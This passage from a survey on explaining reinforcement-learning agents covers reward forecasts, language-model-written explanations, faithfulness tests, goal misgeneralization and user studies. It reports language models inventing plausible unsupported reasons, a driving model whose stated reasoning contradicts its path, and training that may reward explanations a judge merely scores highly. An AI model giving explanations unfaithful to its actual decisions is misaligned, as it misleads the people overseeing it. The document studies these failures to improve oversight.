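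### Rewards laid out in time

*TalkToAgent* needs a simulator to find out when rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, instead have the agent's own network forecast them. Their example is a drone with two paths. One leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, the other past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for the treasure and 3.52 for the coins, which tells a reader very little. The separate forecasts tell much more:

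| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Treasure path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Coin path | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both paths yield 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers the coins because it gets most of them sooner.

They call the method temporal reward decomposition. The network's single Q-value becomes a list of N + 1 numbers, one for each of the next N rewards and one for everything after that:

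$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}],\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+2}],\;\dots,\;\gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[r_{t+N}],\;\mathbb{E}\big[\textstyle\sum_{i\ge N}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i+1}\big]\Big)$$

Like the bars in reward decomposition, the numbers in the list add up to the Q-value, but the list can't be recovered from the total. Training uses the fact that a reward five steps away will be four steps away after the next step. Each number after the first should therefore equal γ times the number one place to the left in the next state's list, and the first should equal the reward just received. As in Juozapaitis and colleagues' method, every forecast assumes that the agent will next take the action that is best overall. When the network was trained only on the sum, the separate numbers were wrong.

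Existing Atari agents retrained in this way scored close to the originals. For long tasks, each number can cover several steps, so 6 numbers covering 5 steps each extend as far ahead as 30 single-step numbers.

When objectives compete, the list can hide information that *TalkToAgent*'s chart shows. If the delivery drone expects 6 points of progress and a collision penalty of 6 in the same second, the two cancel out and the forecast is 0, even though this is the most dangerous moment of the flight. Splitting the forecast by objective as well as by time would show both the progress and the penalty, and the team suggests combining the two methods.

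### Forecasts in a sentence

Most people would find a chart of 40 expected rewards hard to interpret. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) therefore had GPT-4o summarise the forecasts in one sentence, using three different prompts. The shortest contained only the list of numbers and general instructions, including one to ignore values close to zero relative to the rest. Another added a description of the game and its rewards, and the longest also included a picture of the current screen.

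Towers and colleagues report that, in the Ms. Pac-Man survey described earlier, participants who saw a summary with its chart identified the agent's goal correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the advantage came from one goal, losing a life as fast as possible, which people recognised 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could tell it from the others by the sign. For the other three, accuracy was close to chance. People often mistook the agent that was trying to survive for one that was eating dots, an understandable mistake because half a point at every step looks much like one point every two or three steps.

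Participants rated the summaries lowest of the four explanations for understanding, ease and confidence. Videos of the agent in similar past situations did much better, at 53.0%. Since everyone saw the summary and the chart together, the survey cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the chart. An earlier survey in Towers's thesis did not include the reward forecasts. Participants rated videos against heat maps and preferred the videos, but the survey had no questions with right answers.

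### Where the text can go wrong

For the delivery drone, a correct tool would report that the detour gains 5 points on collisions and 1 on signal, and loses 3 on progress and 1 on energy. It might add that the chance of a collision in the gap is 6%. If the language model then writes that the drone avoided the gap "because a collision was likely", it misreports a correct forecast.

In Towers's thesis, GPT-4o misinterpreted some of the numbers it was given. Each brick in the game Breakout is worth 1 point, so an expected reward of 0.27 at a given step means roughly a 27% chance of breaking a brick at that step. The longer prompts explained this. Given only the numbers, GPT-4o correctly described a spike of 0.27, but after reading the description of the game, it wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick "with a high level of confidence". The instruction to ignore relatively small values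 may have contributed, since 0.27 was the highest value in the list. For a peak in Space Invaders, GPT-4o placed the same reward two steps away, three steps away or at the next step, depending on which of the three prompts it received. Anyone with the tool's output can easily find errors like these by checking the text against it.

A tool can also give wrong information about the agent, and then even an accurate description of its output is wrong. For its reward charts, *TalkToAgent* uses an earlier method that simulates only the most probable future. This causes little error when chance has little effect on the outcome, as is probably true of the tanks. But the risk of a collision in the gap is only 6%, so the most probable flight through it has none. The chart would therefore show a collision penalty of 0 for both routes, and totals of 8 for the gap and 5 for the detour. A language model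 could then accurately report that the drone gave up 3 points of progress and 1 of energy to gain 1 point of signal, but the explanation would omit the drone's main reason for taking the detour. Proofreading the text would not reveal the omission, but the check from reward charts would, because the chosen route has the lower total.

The *TalkToAgent* team corrected an error in its DeepSHAP code after producing a chart for the paper. The correction slightly changed the contribution scores. The main conclusions still held, but an exact description of the first chart would have given the wrong scores.

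Finally, the language model may add a plausible reason that comes from neither the tool nor the agent. For example, it may write that the drone took the detour because of strong winds between the buildings, even though the drone has no wind sensor and wind is not among its objectives. Such additions are harder to catch than a wrong number, because a reader has to notice that a sensible statement is unsupported. A checker can't simply delete everything the tool did not report, because some additions are harmless background, such as a remark that walls are hard.

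### Sentences about base stations

*Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management*, the 2025 study of a drone that switches between mobile-network cells, has a similar example. The drone's reward has four weighted terms. The drone earns points for keeping little data waiting to be sent and for keeping signal power and signal quality above their thresholds. It loses points for each handover (a switch to another base station). The trained agent made a median of 12 handovers, compared with 75 under conventional fixed rules.

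To explain a decision, the system gives a language model the agent's ratings of the possible actions, the input values, their DeepSHAP scores, and details such as the drone's identity and the time. In the paper's sample explanation, the drone switched stations because the new one's signal was 40% stronger, and the empty buffer (the store of waiting data) "minimized disruption to ongoing data transmission".

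Both reasons fit the design poorly, although they sound like a network engineer's. The power term gives the same reward for any signal above the threshold, so a 40% stronger signal adds nothing to it unless the old signal was below the threshold. A stronger signal can also send waiting data faster, but here no data was waiting. The paper's introduction even gives an empty buffer as a reason to postpone a handover. DeepSHAP could show that the buffer's state favoured the switch, but not that it did so by limiting disruption, so the language model would have to supply that part itself.

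The study lists three safeguards: templates that restrict the wording, confidence scores for the explanations, and operators who correct mistakes. Templates would help most against invented reasons, provided that every gap in the template is filled with a value from the tool. The study doesn't describe how to calculate the confidence scores. Operators could catch a misquoted signal strength if they saw the measurements, but they would probably miss a wrong attribution score. The study reports no test of the generated sentences.

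A language model may invent reasons based on what it already knows about a familiar task. In the 2026 workshop paper *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues asked three models to explain why agents had failed in two games. They also disguised one of the games, Lunar Lander, by removing its name and reversing the state description. GPT-5 scored the explanations for the disguised game about as high as those for the original, or slightly higher. This suggests that the models were using the recorded flight and not just reciting what they knew, although a capable model may still recognize such a well-known game under a light disguise. Adding the game's official documentation to the prompt lowered the scores, mainly because the answers became longer and followed the instructions less closely.

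### Prompting, tree search and fine-tuning

A team at the University of Luxembourg tested generated explanations more systematically. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, used agents for Lunar Lander and for Cartpole, a simpler game of balancing a pole on a cart. Each language model received the state, the action, attribution scores, the rules of the game and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It then had to explain the action in one of three ways:

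- With plain prompting, the model reasons step by step and writes one explanation.
- Tree search starts from that explanation. The model criticises it, rewrites it and scores the new version. After four rounds of choosing a promising version to improve, the program returns the one with the best score.
- For fine-tuning, the team first trained the model further on 500 explanations per game. OpenAI's o1-preview had written these, and people had checked them.

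Experts rated the results from 0 to 2 on two scales. Soundness is whether the explanation is logical and fits the physics of the game. Saying that the lander fired its left engine to correct a tilt to the right scores 0, because that engine has the opposite effect. Fidelity is whether the text names the inputs with the highest attribution scores. An unsound explanation automatically gets 0 for fidelity too. These are the average soundness scores for Lunar Lander:

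| Model | Prompting | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The two models built for step-by-step reasoning made almost no mistakes with any method, and stronger models have appeared since. For the others, the best method depended on size. GPT-4o could criticise and improve its own work, while the small Llama models gained much more from fine-tuning on examples. Both Llama models did worse with fine-tuning and self-criticism combined than with fine-tuning alone, probably because the self-criticism prompts were unlike anything in the examples.

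The main weakness of the small models' tree search was scoring, because good criticism helps little if the program then picks the wrong version. When DeepSeek R1 scored the versions written by the 70B model, soundness rose from 1.22 to 1.90. When R1 supplied only the criticism, soundness rose to just 1.27.

The test covered 15 situations per game, and its fidelity scale compares the text with the attribution scores, not with the agent. A perfect score of 2 means that the text named the right inputs according to the attribution tool, so a text that accurately reported incorrect attribution scores would still have received a 2.

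### A language model as the judge

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so Belouadah and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each rate every Lunar Lander explanation. The final score was the one that at least two models gave, or the highest of the three if they all disagreed.

The panel matched the experts' soundness score in 76.3% of cases and their fidelity score in 72.2%. That sounds better than it is. The experts had given 148 of the 198 explanations full marks for soundness and 140 full marks for fidelity, so a judge that always awarded 2 would have matched them in 74.7% and 70.7% of cases. Weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and takes account of how far apart the scores are, came to 0.627 and 0.611, where 1 is perfect agreement. (The abstract reports 0.77, which probably comes from a later set with added mistakes.)

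The panel recognised about two-thirds of the unsound explanations and gave full marks to roughly 18% of them. The experts had rated 12 explanations as partly sound, and the panel scored only one of these correctly. The team then planted typical errors in good explanations, which raised the number of unsound ones to 95. The panel caught 76 of the 95 (80%), but planted errors may be easier to spot than those models make on their own.

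Many of the judges' mistakes on partly correct answers had one of two causes. The judges sometimes took wording too literally, for instance by treating "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". This problem largely disappeared when the judge and writer were from the same company's model family. The judges also gave full marks to fluent explanations that got one effect right and left others vague. Tree search could reinforce this bias, because its scoring prompt gives correct explanations up to 2 extra points for fluency.

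In small environments, exact calculation can replace the judge. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) computed the true chance of reaching the goal from every state and after every action in seven environments. They then asked three language models questions such as which action was best, which of two states was safer, and whether the goal was still reachable. They chose mostly difficult cases. A reasoning model passed 85% and a mid-sized model 70%, while a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing.

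A language model that wrongly classifies a dead end as safe can hardly explain why an agent avoided it, so passing these tests is a minimum requirement. But the questions are about the best possible behaviour, which a trained agent may not follow. A model could also correctly identify the detour as the best route and still give a made-up reason for why the drone took it.

### Fluency and faithfulness

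In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) reports that as summaries of an agent's whole policy became more abstract and fluent, it became harder to tell whether they were true of the agent. The summaries came from SySLLM, a method by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues. It translates an agent's recorded experience into text, which a language model condenses in stages into an account of the agent's goals, habits and typical failures. The results resembled analyses written by experts, and users strongly preferred them to demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. SySLLM writes several summaries and merges them into one to reduce random variation, but a plausible mistake that appears in most of the drafts will probably survive.

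Admoni's other line of work tries to measure faithfulness directly in language models that explain their own answers. The method scores how much each part of the input influenced the answer and the explanation, then compares the two. In a large set of tests, this agreement had little to do with how often the model answered correctly, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give more faithful explanations. Comparing how the inputs ranked by score was more reliable than comparing the sizes of the scores. Further training on preferred explanations improved the agreement without making the answers worse.

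The delivery drone's case is different because one network controls the drone and a separate language model writes the explanation. The language model's text depends partly on the tool's output and the instructions in the prompt, neither of which is an input to the drone. A direct comparison would therefore require translating the words back into the drone's sensor readings or objectives. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* by turning sentences into rules that a program can run. "The gap is too narrow" could become such a rule if it were given a width in metres, but "to stay safe" could become one only after somebody decided what the drone would do differently if that explanation were false.

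## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the agent

The explanation "I take the detour when the gap is narrow" predicts how the drone will behave, so a program can check it against recorded flights. Terra and colleagues developed a full procedure for such checks, which involves turning sentences about an agent into rules, scoring the rules against the agent's recorded actions, and then using the rules in place of the agent to control the environment.

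### From sentences to rules

The tests used trained agents for Cartpole, Lunar Lander, Mountain Car (in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill) and a simulated mobile network. The network agent controls the antennas of seven base stations that serve 10,000 users. At each step, it tilts an antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it unchanged. It has two objectives, with a reward of 0.6 for signal power above a threshold and 0.4 for a signal sufficiently clear of interference.

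The sentences come from about 10,000 recorded steps for each agent:

1. The program turns every measurement into a level, such as "low" or "high". It puts the threshold at the median, or uses a small decision tree to find the value that best separates the agent's actions.
2. For each action, it groups similar situations in which the agent took that action, keeps the most frequent ones in each group, and notes the levels they share.
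3. A template writes the shared levels out as a condition, for instance that interference is below medium and throughput is low, and joins alternative conditions with "or".

A language model only translates the user's question into a database query. The team also tried letting language models write the text, but the models left out part of the data.

To turn the text into rules, the program gives each condition c listed under an action a the weight

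$$w(c,a)=\frac{N_{ca}}{N_c}$$

N_c is the number of recorded situations that meet the condition, and N_ca is the number of those in which the agent took action a. (The printed formula has a different denominator, but the description in the text matches N_c.) If the drone came to 50 narrow gaps and took the detour at 45 of them, "narrow" has a weight of 0.9 for the detour and 0.1 for flying through. In a new situation, the rules add up each action's weights across all the conditions the situation meets and pick the action with the highest sum. If the situation meets no conditions, they use the nearest one.

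Coverage is the share of recorded situations that meet at least one condition, and accuracy is the share of the agent's actions that the rules reproduce. Accuracy can flatter an explanation when one action dominates. If the drone takes the detour at 95 gaps out of 100, the rule "always take the detour" is 95% accurate and has nothing to say about the other five. Recall exposes this. For a given action, it is the share of the agent's uses of that action that the rules reproduce, here 0% for flying through. Precision is the share of the rules' predictions of an action that are right, and F1 combines the two:

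$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With only two levels per measurement, and averaged over several settings, the rules scored as follows:

| Environment | Coverage | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cartpole | 98.3% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| Lunar Lander | 82.8% | 41.4% | 36.4% | 28.9% |
| Mountain Car | 98.5% | 75.1% | 59.6% | 54.0% |
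| Antenna tilt | 96.9% | 72.6% | 57.3% | 52.4% |

These scores may be somewhat generous, because the team computed them on the same recordings that had produced the explanations.

### Letting the rules take over

In Cartpole, the rules matched 73% of the agent's actions but earned only 17% of the best return for the game. Terra and colleagues attribute this to a few critical moments when a wrong action ruins the rest of the game. The rules' mistakes also lead to situations the agent would never have allowed, so the recordings don't show what to do in them.

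The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. In Lunar Lander, an older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, had the higher F1 (35.1% against 28.9%), but its rules controlled the lander less well. In Mountain Car, going from two levels to five raised F1 from 60.9% to 86.9% and left the return almost unchanged, at about −69 on a scale where −100 is failure. Adding a sixth level barely affected F1, but the return dropped to −82.

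The antenna results matter most for an agent with competing objectives, because the team also recorded what the rules earned on each objective. These are average rewards per step, multiplied by ten:

| Controller | Actions matched | Signal power | Signal quality | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original agent | – | 2.89 | 2.65 | 5.54 |
| Rules with two levels | 70.4% | 2.93 | 2.51 | 5.44 |
| Rules with six levels | 80.2% | 2.82 | 2.23 | 5.05 |

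The six-level rules match more of the agent's actions than the two-level rules do, but they lose 16% of its reward for quality and only 2% of its reward for power. Their mistakes mostly reduce quality, so they describe an agent with a different trade-off. The two-level rules stay closer to the agent's reward on both objectives. Picking the explanation that matches more actions would therefore mislead someone who wants to know how the agent balances power and quality.

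Even if the rules are run and their return is measured, their actions still need to be compared with the agent's. A set of rules could earn exactly the same return by taking different actions, which would make it a poor explanation of the agent even though it is a good controller.

### The same actions for different reasons

A score for matched actions holds only under the conditions of the test. The graphs that Shefin and colleagues drew for their simulated agent predicted its actions much less well under attack. A score can also leave out wrong predictions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from the behaviour of a simulated car that has to cross an intersection quickly without hitting anyone. The rules amount to speeding up only when no other vehicle is in the way. For each action, the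 team measures an "activation rate", which is how often the rules imply that action when the car takes it. This is recall, which doesn't penalise predicting an action too often, so the rule "always accelerate" would score 100% for acceleration.

Even a perfect match with the agent's behaviour would not show why the agent acts as it does. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert taxi driver, varying only the random starting point of training. The taxi had to finish five jobs without running out of fuel. Instead of sampling trips, they computed every situation each network could reach and what it would do there. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically.

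The team then used gradients to rank the taxi's ten inputs by their influence on each network. Fuel ranked above the taxi's east–west position in some networks and below it in others. An explanation such as "it turned back mainly because of its fuel" could therefore be right for one network and wrong for another, even though no observer of the five-job task could tell the networks apart.

The team picked five networks that were all certain to finish five jobs and tested them on seven. Their chances of success were 0%, 100%, 0%, 17.6% and 94%. This shows that networks can behave identically in one setting and still differ in ways that matter in another. It doesn't show that the differences in ranking caused these results, and gradients are an imperfect guide to what a network relies on.

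### Removing what is said to matter

If the depth camera really led the drone to take the detour, the drone should choose differently without it. According to Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement-learning researchers commonly measure fidelity by removing the inputs, moments or training data that an explanation marks as critical and seeing how much worse the agent does. They can also remove everything the explanation marks as unimportant, which should make little difference.

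For single decisions, one can count changed actions. Over N recorded situations, the score is

$$F^{+}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\pi(s_i\setminus m_i)\neq \pi(s_i)\big]$$

Here m_i is the set of inputs marked as important in situation s_i, and the bracket equals 1 if removing them changes the policy's action. F⁻ is computed by removing all the other inputs instead. A good explanation has a high F⁺ and a low F⁻. An explanation that marks every input automatically gets a low F⁻, so a fair comparison requires explanations that mark the same number of inputs.

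An input can be removed in several ways. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses two on a policy for treating patients. One cuts every connection from the input into the network. The other shuffles the input's values among the recorded situations and counts how often the chosen action changes. Cutting the connections has the same effect as setting the input to zero, which may be a meaningful value. If the input is a drone's signal strength, for example, zero could mean total loss of contact, so the drone would react to an emergency and not to a missing reading.

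Moments can be removed too. *RICE* (2024) tests explanations that mark the most important stretch of an agent's run. The researchers let the agent play up to that stretch, force it to act at random there, and then hand control back. The score is

$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}}-\log\frac{l}{L}$$

where d is the average change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the run. If randomising a tenth of the run causes half the largest possible change, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If it causes only a tenth of that change, the score is 0. The second term keeps an explanation from scoring well merely by marking a long stretch.

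The same researchers used their explanations to guide further training, restarting agents partly from the moments marked as critical. For a simulated car, this raised the reward from 10.3 to 17.0, while restarting from random moments raised it only to 11.7. For a one-legged hopping robot, critical and random moments led to nearly the same reward (3,664 and 3,649).

A high score shows that a lot depended on what the agent did in that stretch, but not what the agent was trying to achieve. A drone halfway through a narrow gap will score high whether it entered the gap to save time or to save energy, because almost any random movement there hits a wall.

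### Inputs the agent has never seen

Suppose an engineer blacks out the wall in the drone's depth image, and the drone swerves. Black may mean a distance of zero, so the drone could be swerving to avoid an object that seems to touch its camera. No such image occurred in training, so the network's response to it is weak evidence about the wall's role.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls behaviour on such inputs extrapolation, and cites earlier work by Hooker and colleagues in which this kind of breakdown could account for all of an explanation's apparent faithfulness. The effect can reverse a ranking. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found cases in which completely random explanations got better standard removal scores than those matching the known right answer.

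Hooker and colleagues retrained the network on inputs with the marked parts removed, so that it would be used to gaps in the input. If the retrained network still does well, the removed parts can't have been essential. However, the shape of a gap can reveal what was removed, as when a black patch has the outline of a wall. The method also requires training a new network for every explanation method tested. Retraining an agent, such as a drone, may also change the reasons for its choices, and the explanation was about the original reasons.

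To reduce retraining, Zheng and colleagues train a copy of the network a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share. The copy learns to handle missing parts, and because these are chosen at random, they give no hint about the answer. In the test, they remove a random selection of the parts that the explanation marks, never exceeding the share used in training. To check the method, they spoiled good explanations by increasing amounts, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their score recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did on images, text and time series. They did not test it on reinforcement-learning agents, and anyone who does should first check that the adjusted copy still acts like the original.

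Another option is to fill the gap with something realistic, such as a wall slightly further away. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as the principled solution, but it requires another model to generate the replacements, and that model must also be verified. When the environment is a simulator, researchers can instead move its existing objects around, as Atrey and colleagues did in their Atari games, and don't need the extra model.

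Shapley values have the same weakness if missing inputs are filled in independently of each other, a common approximation that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) discusses. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes how someone can change a model's Shapley explanation by changing the model's outputs only on unrealistic inputs. A removal test that uses the same unrealistic inputs might then confirm the manipulated explanation.

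Realistic replacements can also hide a factor's influence. If the signal is always poor in narrow gaps, the only realistic signal reading for a narrow gap is a poor one. Replacing the reading therefore changes nothing, and the signal appears not to matter in the test, even for a drone that bases its choices almost entirely on signal.

### Comparing forecasts with returns

Reward charts contain forecasts, and these allow a more direct check. Run the agent from a given situation, add up the discounted rewards that follow for one objective, and compare the sum with the forecast. For objective c, the average error over N runs is

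$$b_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[Q_c(s_i,a_i)-\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^{k}r_{c,i,k}\Big]$$

where r_{c,i,k} is the reward for objective c that arrives k steps after the action in run i. The comparison has to be separate for each objective, since errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. To check the bars for a rejected action, one has to force the agent to take it first, as CrystalBox's developers did.

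This test takes many flights when the event is rare. The drone's collision forecast for the gap is −6, meaning a 6% chance of losing 100 points. A single flight through the gap loses either 0 or 100 points, so it is almost no help in checking the forecast. After 100 flights, the average still has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Reducing that to half a point takes roughly 2,250 flights, which is feasible in a simulator but not with a real drone.

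As with CrystalBox, a pass shows that the forecasts are a good guide to consequences, not that the agent used them when it chose.

### Two reasons that fit every flight

Suppose that in every recorded flight, the narrow gaps had poor radio signal and the wide gaps had good signal, and the drone always detoured around the narrow ones. "It avoids collisions" and "it avoids poor signal" would then predict the same actions. As rules, both would score 100% for coverage, accuracy, recall and F1, and no amount of further data from the same district would distinguish between them.

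A narrow gap with good signal does separate them. If the drone still takes the detour, poor signal cannot be what it is avoiding. If it flies through, the risk of collision was not enough to stop it. The outcome depends on how its forecasts add up. Here are three drones, for all of which the detour costs 3 points of progress and 1 of energy:

| Gain from the detour at a narrow gap with poor signal | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
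|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collisions | +5 | +1 | +3 |
| Signal | +1 | +5 | +3 |
| Total, including the cost of 4 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| **Choice at other gaps** | | | |
| Narrow, good signal | detour (+1) | gap (−3) | gap (−1) |
| Wide, poor signal | gap (−3) | detour (+1) | gap (−1) |
| Wide, good signal | gap (−4) | gap (−4) | gap (−4) |

Drone A, from the earlier sections, takes the detour to avoid collisions, while drone B takes it to keep its signal. Drone C takes it only when both reasons apply. At a narrow gap with good signal, B and C both fly through, so an engineer who tested only that gap would conclude that C detours because of signal and not collisions. Testing a wide gap with poor signal would reveal the mistake, because B takes the detour there and C flies through.

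*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the explanations "it goes for the coin" and "it goes to the right" both fitted every training run. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Varying the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level found coins anywhere.

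Such a test needs a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right will pick up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program that only moved right and jumped at random got the randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time, and that a normally trained agent did just 3.63% better. Without the program's result for comparison, the agent's success rate would look like evidence that it had learned to pursue the coin.

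A single test also rules out only one competing explanation. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to conclude that it was simply moving right. They also found that the agent's actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a chart of the critic's forecasts could have misrepresented what the actor was pursuing.

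A narrow gap with good signal is new to the drone, like a blacked-out image. But such gaps can exist, and someone may send the drone to a district full of them, so it is worth knowing how it behaves there, whatever the reason.

### When the agent writes out its reasoning

Some newer robots and vehicles produce their own explanations. They use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and that in some cases write a few sentences of reasoning before acting. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies this reasoning in self-driving cars. The paper's model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it ("yield", "keep lane") and then outputs a path.

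They distinguish two standards. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if the action is computed through it. Overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right", and the car should turn right, with no other route by which the camera image could restore the original plan. Behavioural faithfulness asks only for consistency that one can check by reading the text and looking at the path. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs:

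$$\mathcal{F}=R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

Here o is the camera image, z₁ the description, z₂ the justification, z₃ the named manoeuvre and a the path. Each R is 1 if the two items are consistent and 0 if not, so a single contradiction makes the product 0. A mechanistically faithful model would pass all five checks, but so could a model that computes its path directly from the image and separately writes a matching explanation.

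Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the pairs. On 100 examples, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The team trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on Gemini's judgements and used it to reward a driving model for consistency as well as for a good path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on American ones, the results were:

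| Further training | All five pairs consistent | Path error |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Rewarded for path only | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Rewarded for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Rewarded by Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Consistency was 18 points higher than with training for the path alone, but the path error was about 4% larger. Gemini also scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce explanations that Gemini scores highly.

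To test whether a model's text and path respond together to the scene, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained only for its path wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. The model trained with Pinocchio mentioned the hazard appropriately in 18.2% of scenes, adjusted its path in 31.8%, and did both coherently in 7.6%. They describe that 7.6% as 1.6 times the figure for Alpamayo 1.5, a leading driving model, but the counts are only five scenes and three. With counts this small, the finding that all the models scored low is more reliable than the difference between them.

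This test is still behavioural because it changes the scene rather than the written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues consider interventions on the text too impractical for training, but such interventions are more feasible for testing. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) tests language models that explain their own answers. It runs the model on an original and an altered question, copies internal activations from the original run into the altered one, and measures how much this restores the original answer. It alters the question by swapping in other words, since random noise can leave the model unable to process the task.

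A mechanistic test is easy for a drone that adds up four forecasts and takes the action with the highest total. An engineer can leave the signal forecast out of the sum and see whether the choice changes. This can correct a wrong conclusion drawn from the drone's behavior at the new gap. Suppose that drone B has met poor signal only in narrow gaps, and so learned to forecast signal loss from the gap's width in the camera image. At a narrow gap with good signal, it still forecasts signal loss and takes the detour, and the engineer wrongly concludes that it is avoiding a collision. Leaving out the signal forecast changes the total from +2 to −3 and the drone flies through, which shows that the signal forecast caused the detour.

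## Testing whether explanations help people

Researchers test whether an explanation is useful by giving people a task with a right answer, such as predicting the agent's next action or working out which objective it gives the most weight, and comparing the results with different explanations or with none. Sukkerd and colleagues tested their delivery robot this way, and its account of rejected routes made people much better at judging whether a route suited their priorities. Experiments on heat maps, reward bars, video clips and written rules have given more mixed results.

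### Heat maps, reward bars or both

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects each turn. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harm to its friends or itself. The 124 participants were students who had never taken a course in AI. All saw the game and the agent's moves. One group also saw reward bars, another saw heat maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

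Each possible attack had six reward bars, and each bar had five heat maps, one for each kind of change the team tested. To make the maps, the team changed one property of an object at a time. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, swapped large for small or a fort for a city, or altered an object's health by 30%. An object appeared bright on a bar's map if the change had a large effect on the reward forecast shown by that bar.

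For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of the agent's main principles.

People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The paper concludes that people needed both, but this is less certain, because a group that saw only one display may not differ significantly from either the control group or the group that saw both. When the team pooled the groups, people with reward bars did better than people without them (p = 0.012), while the evidence for heat maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The scoring list included the principle that the agent maximizes its score, which the bars more or less show.

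The bars also helped some people find a fault. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. The trained agent attacked a friend only if it had no other choice. But the team had trained it with a form of SARSA, whose forecasts account for the random moves an agent makes while exploring, and some of those moves hit friends. It is impressive that eight students without any training in AI spotted this, although most of those who saw the bars did not.

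Predictions didn't improve in the same way. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group got better with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both displays did worst and the control group did best. At one of these, control participants correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both displays tried to consider everything they had seen. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

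### Decisive moments

A person can't watch everything an agent does, so someone has to choose which moments to explain. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, runs the agent many times and scores each moment's importance as the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. Osika and colleagues used the same difference to compare policies. HIGHLIGHTS then shows a short clip around each of the highest-scoring moments. The score is sensitive to terrible actions that the agent would never take. If the delivery drone at the gap could also fly straight into a wall, with a Q-value of −100, the importance would be 4 − (−100) = 104, and every moment near a wall would be rated as important. A variant subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead, which gives 4 − 2 = 2.

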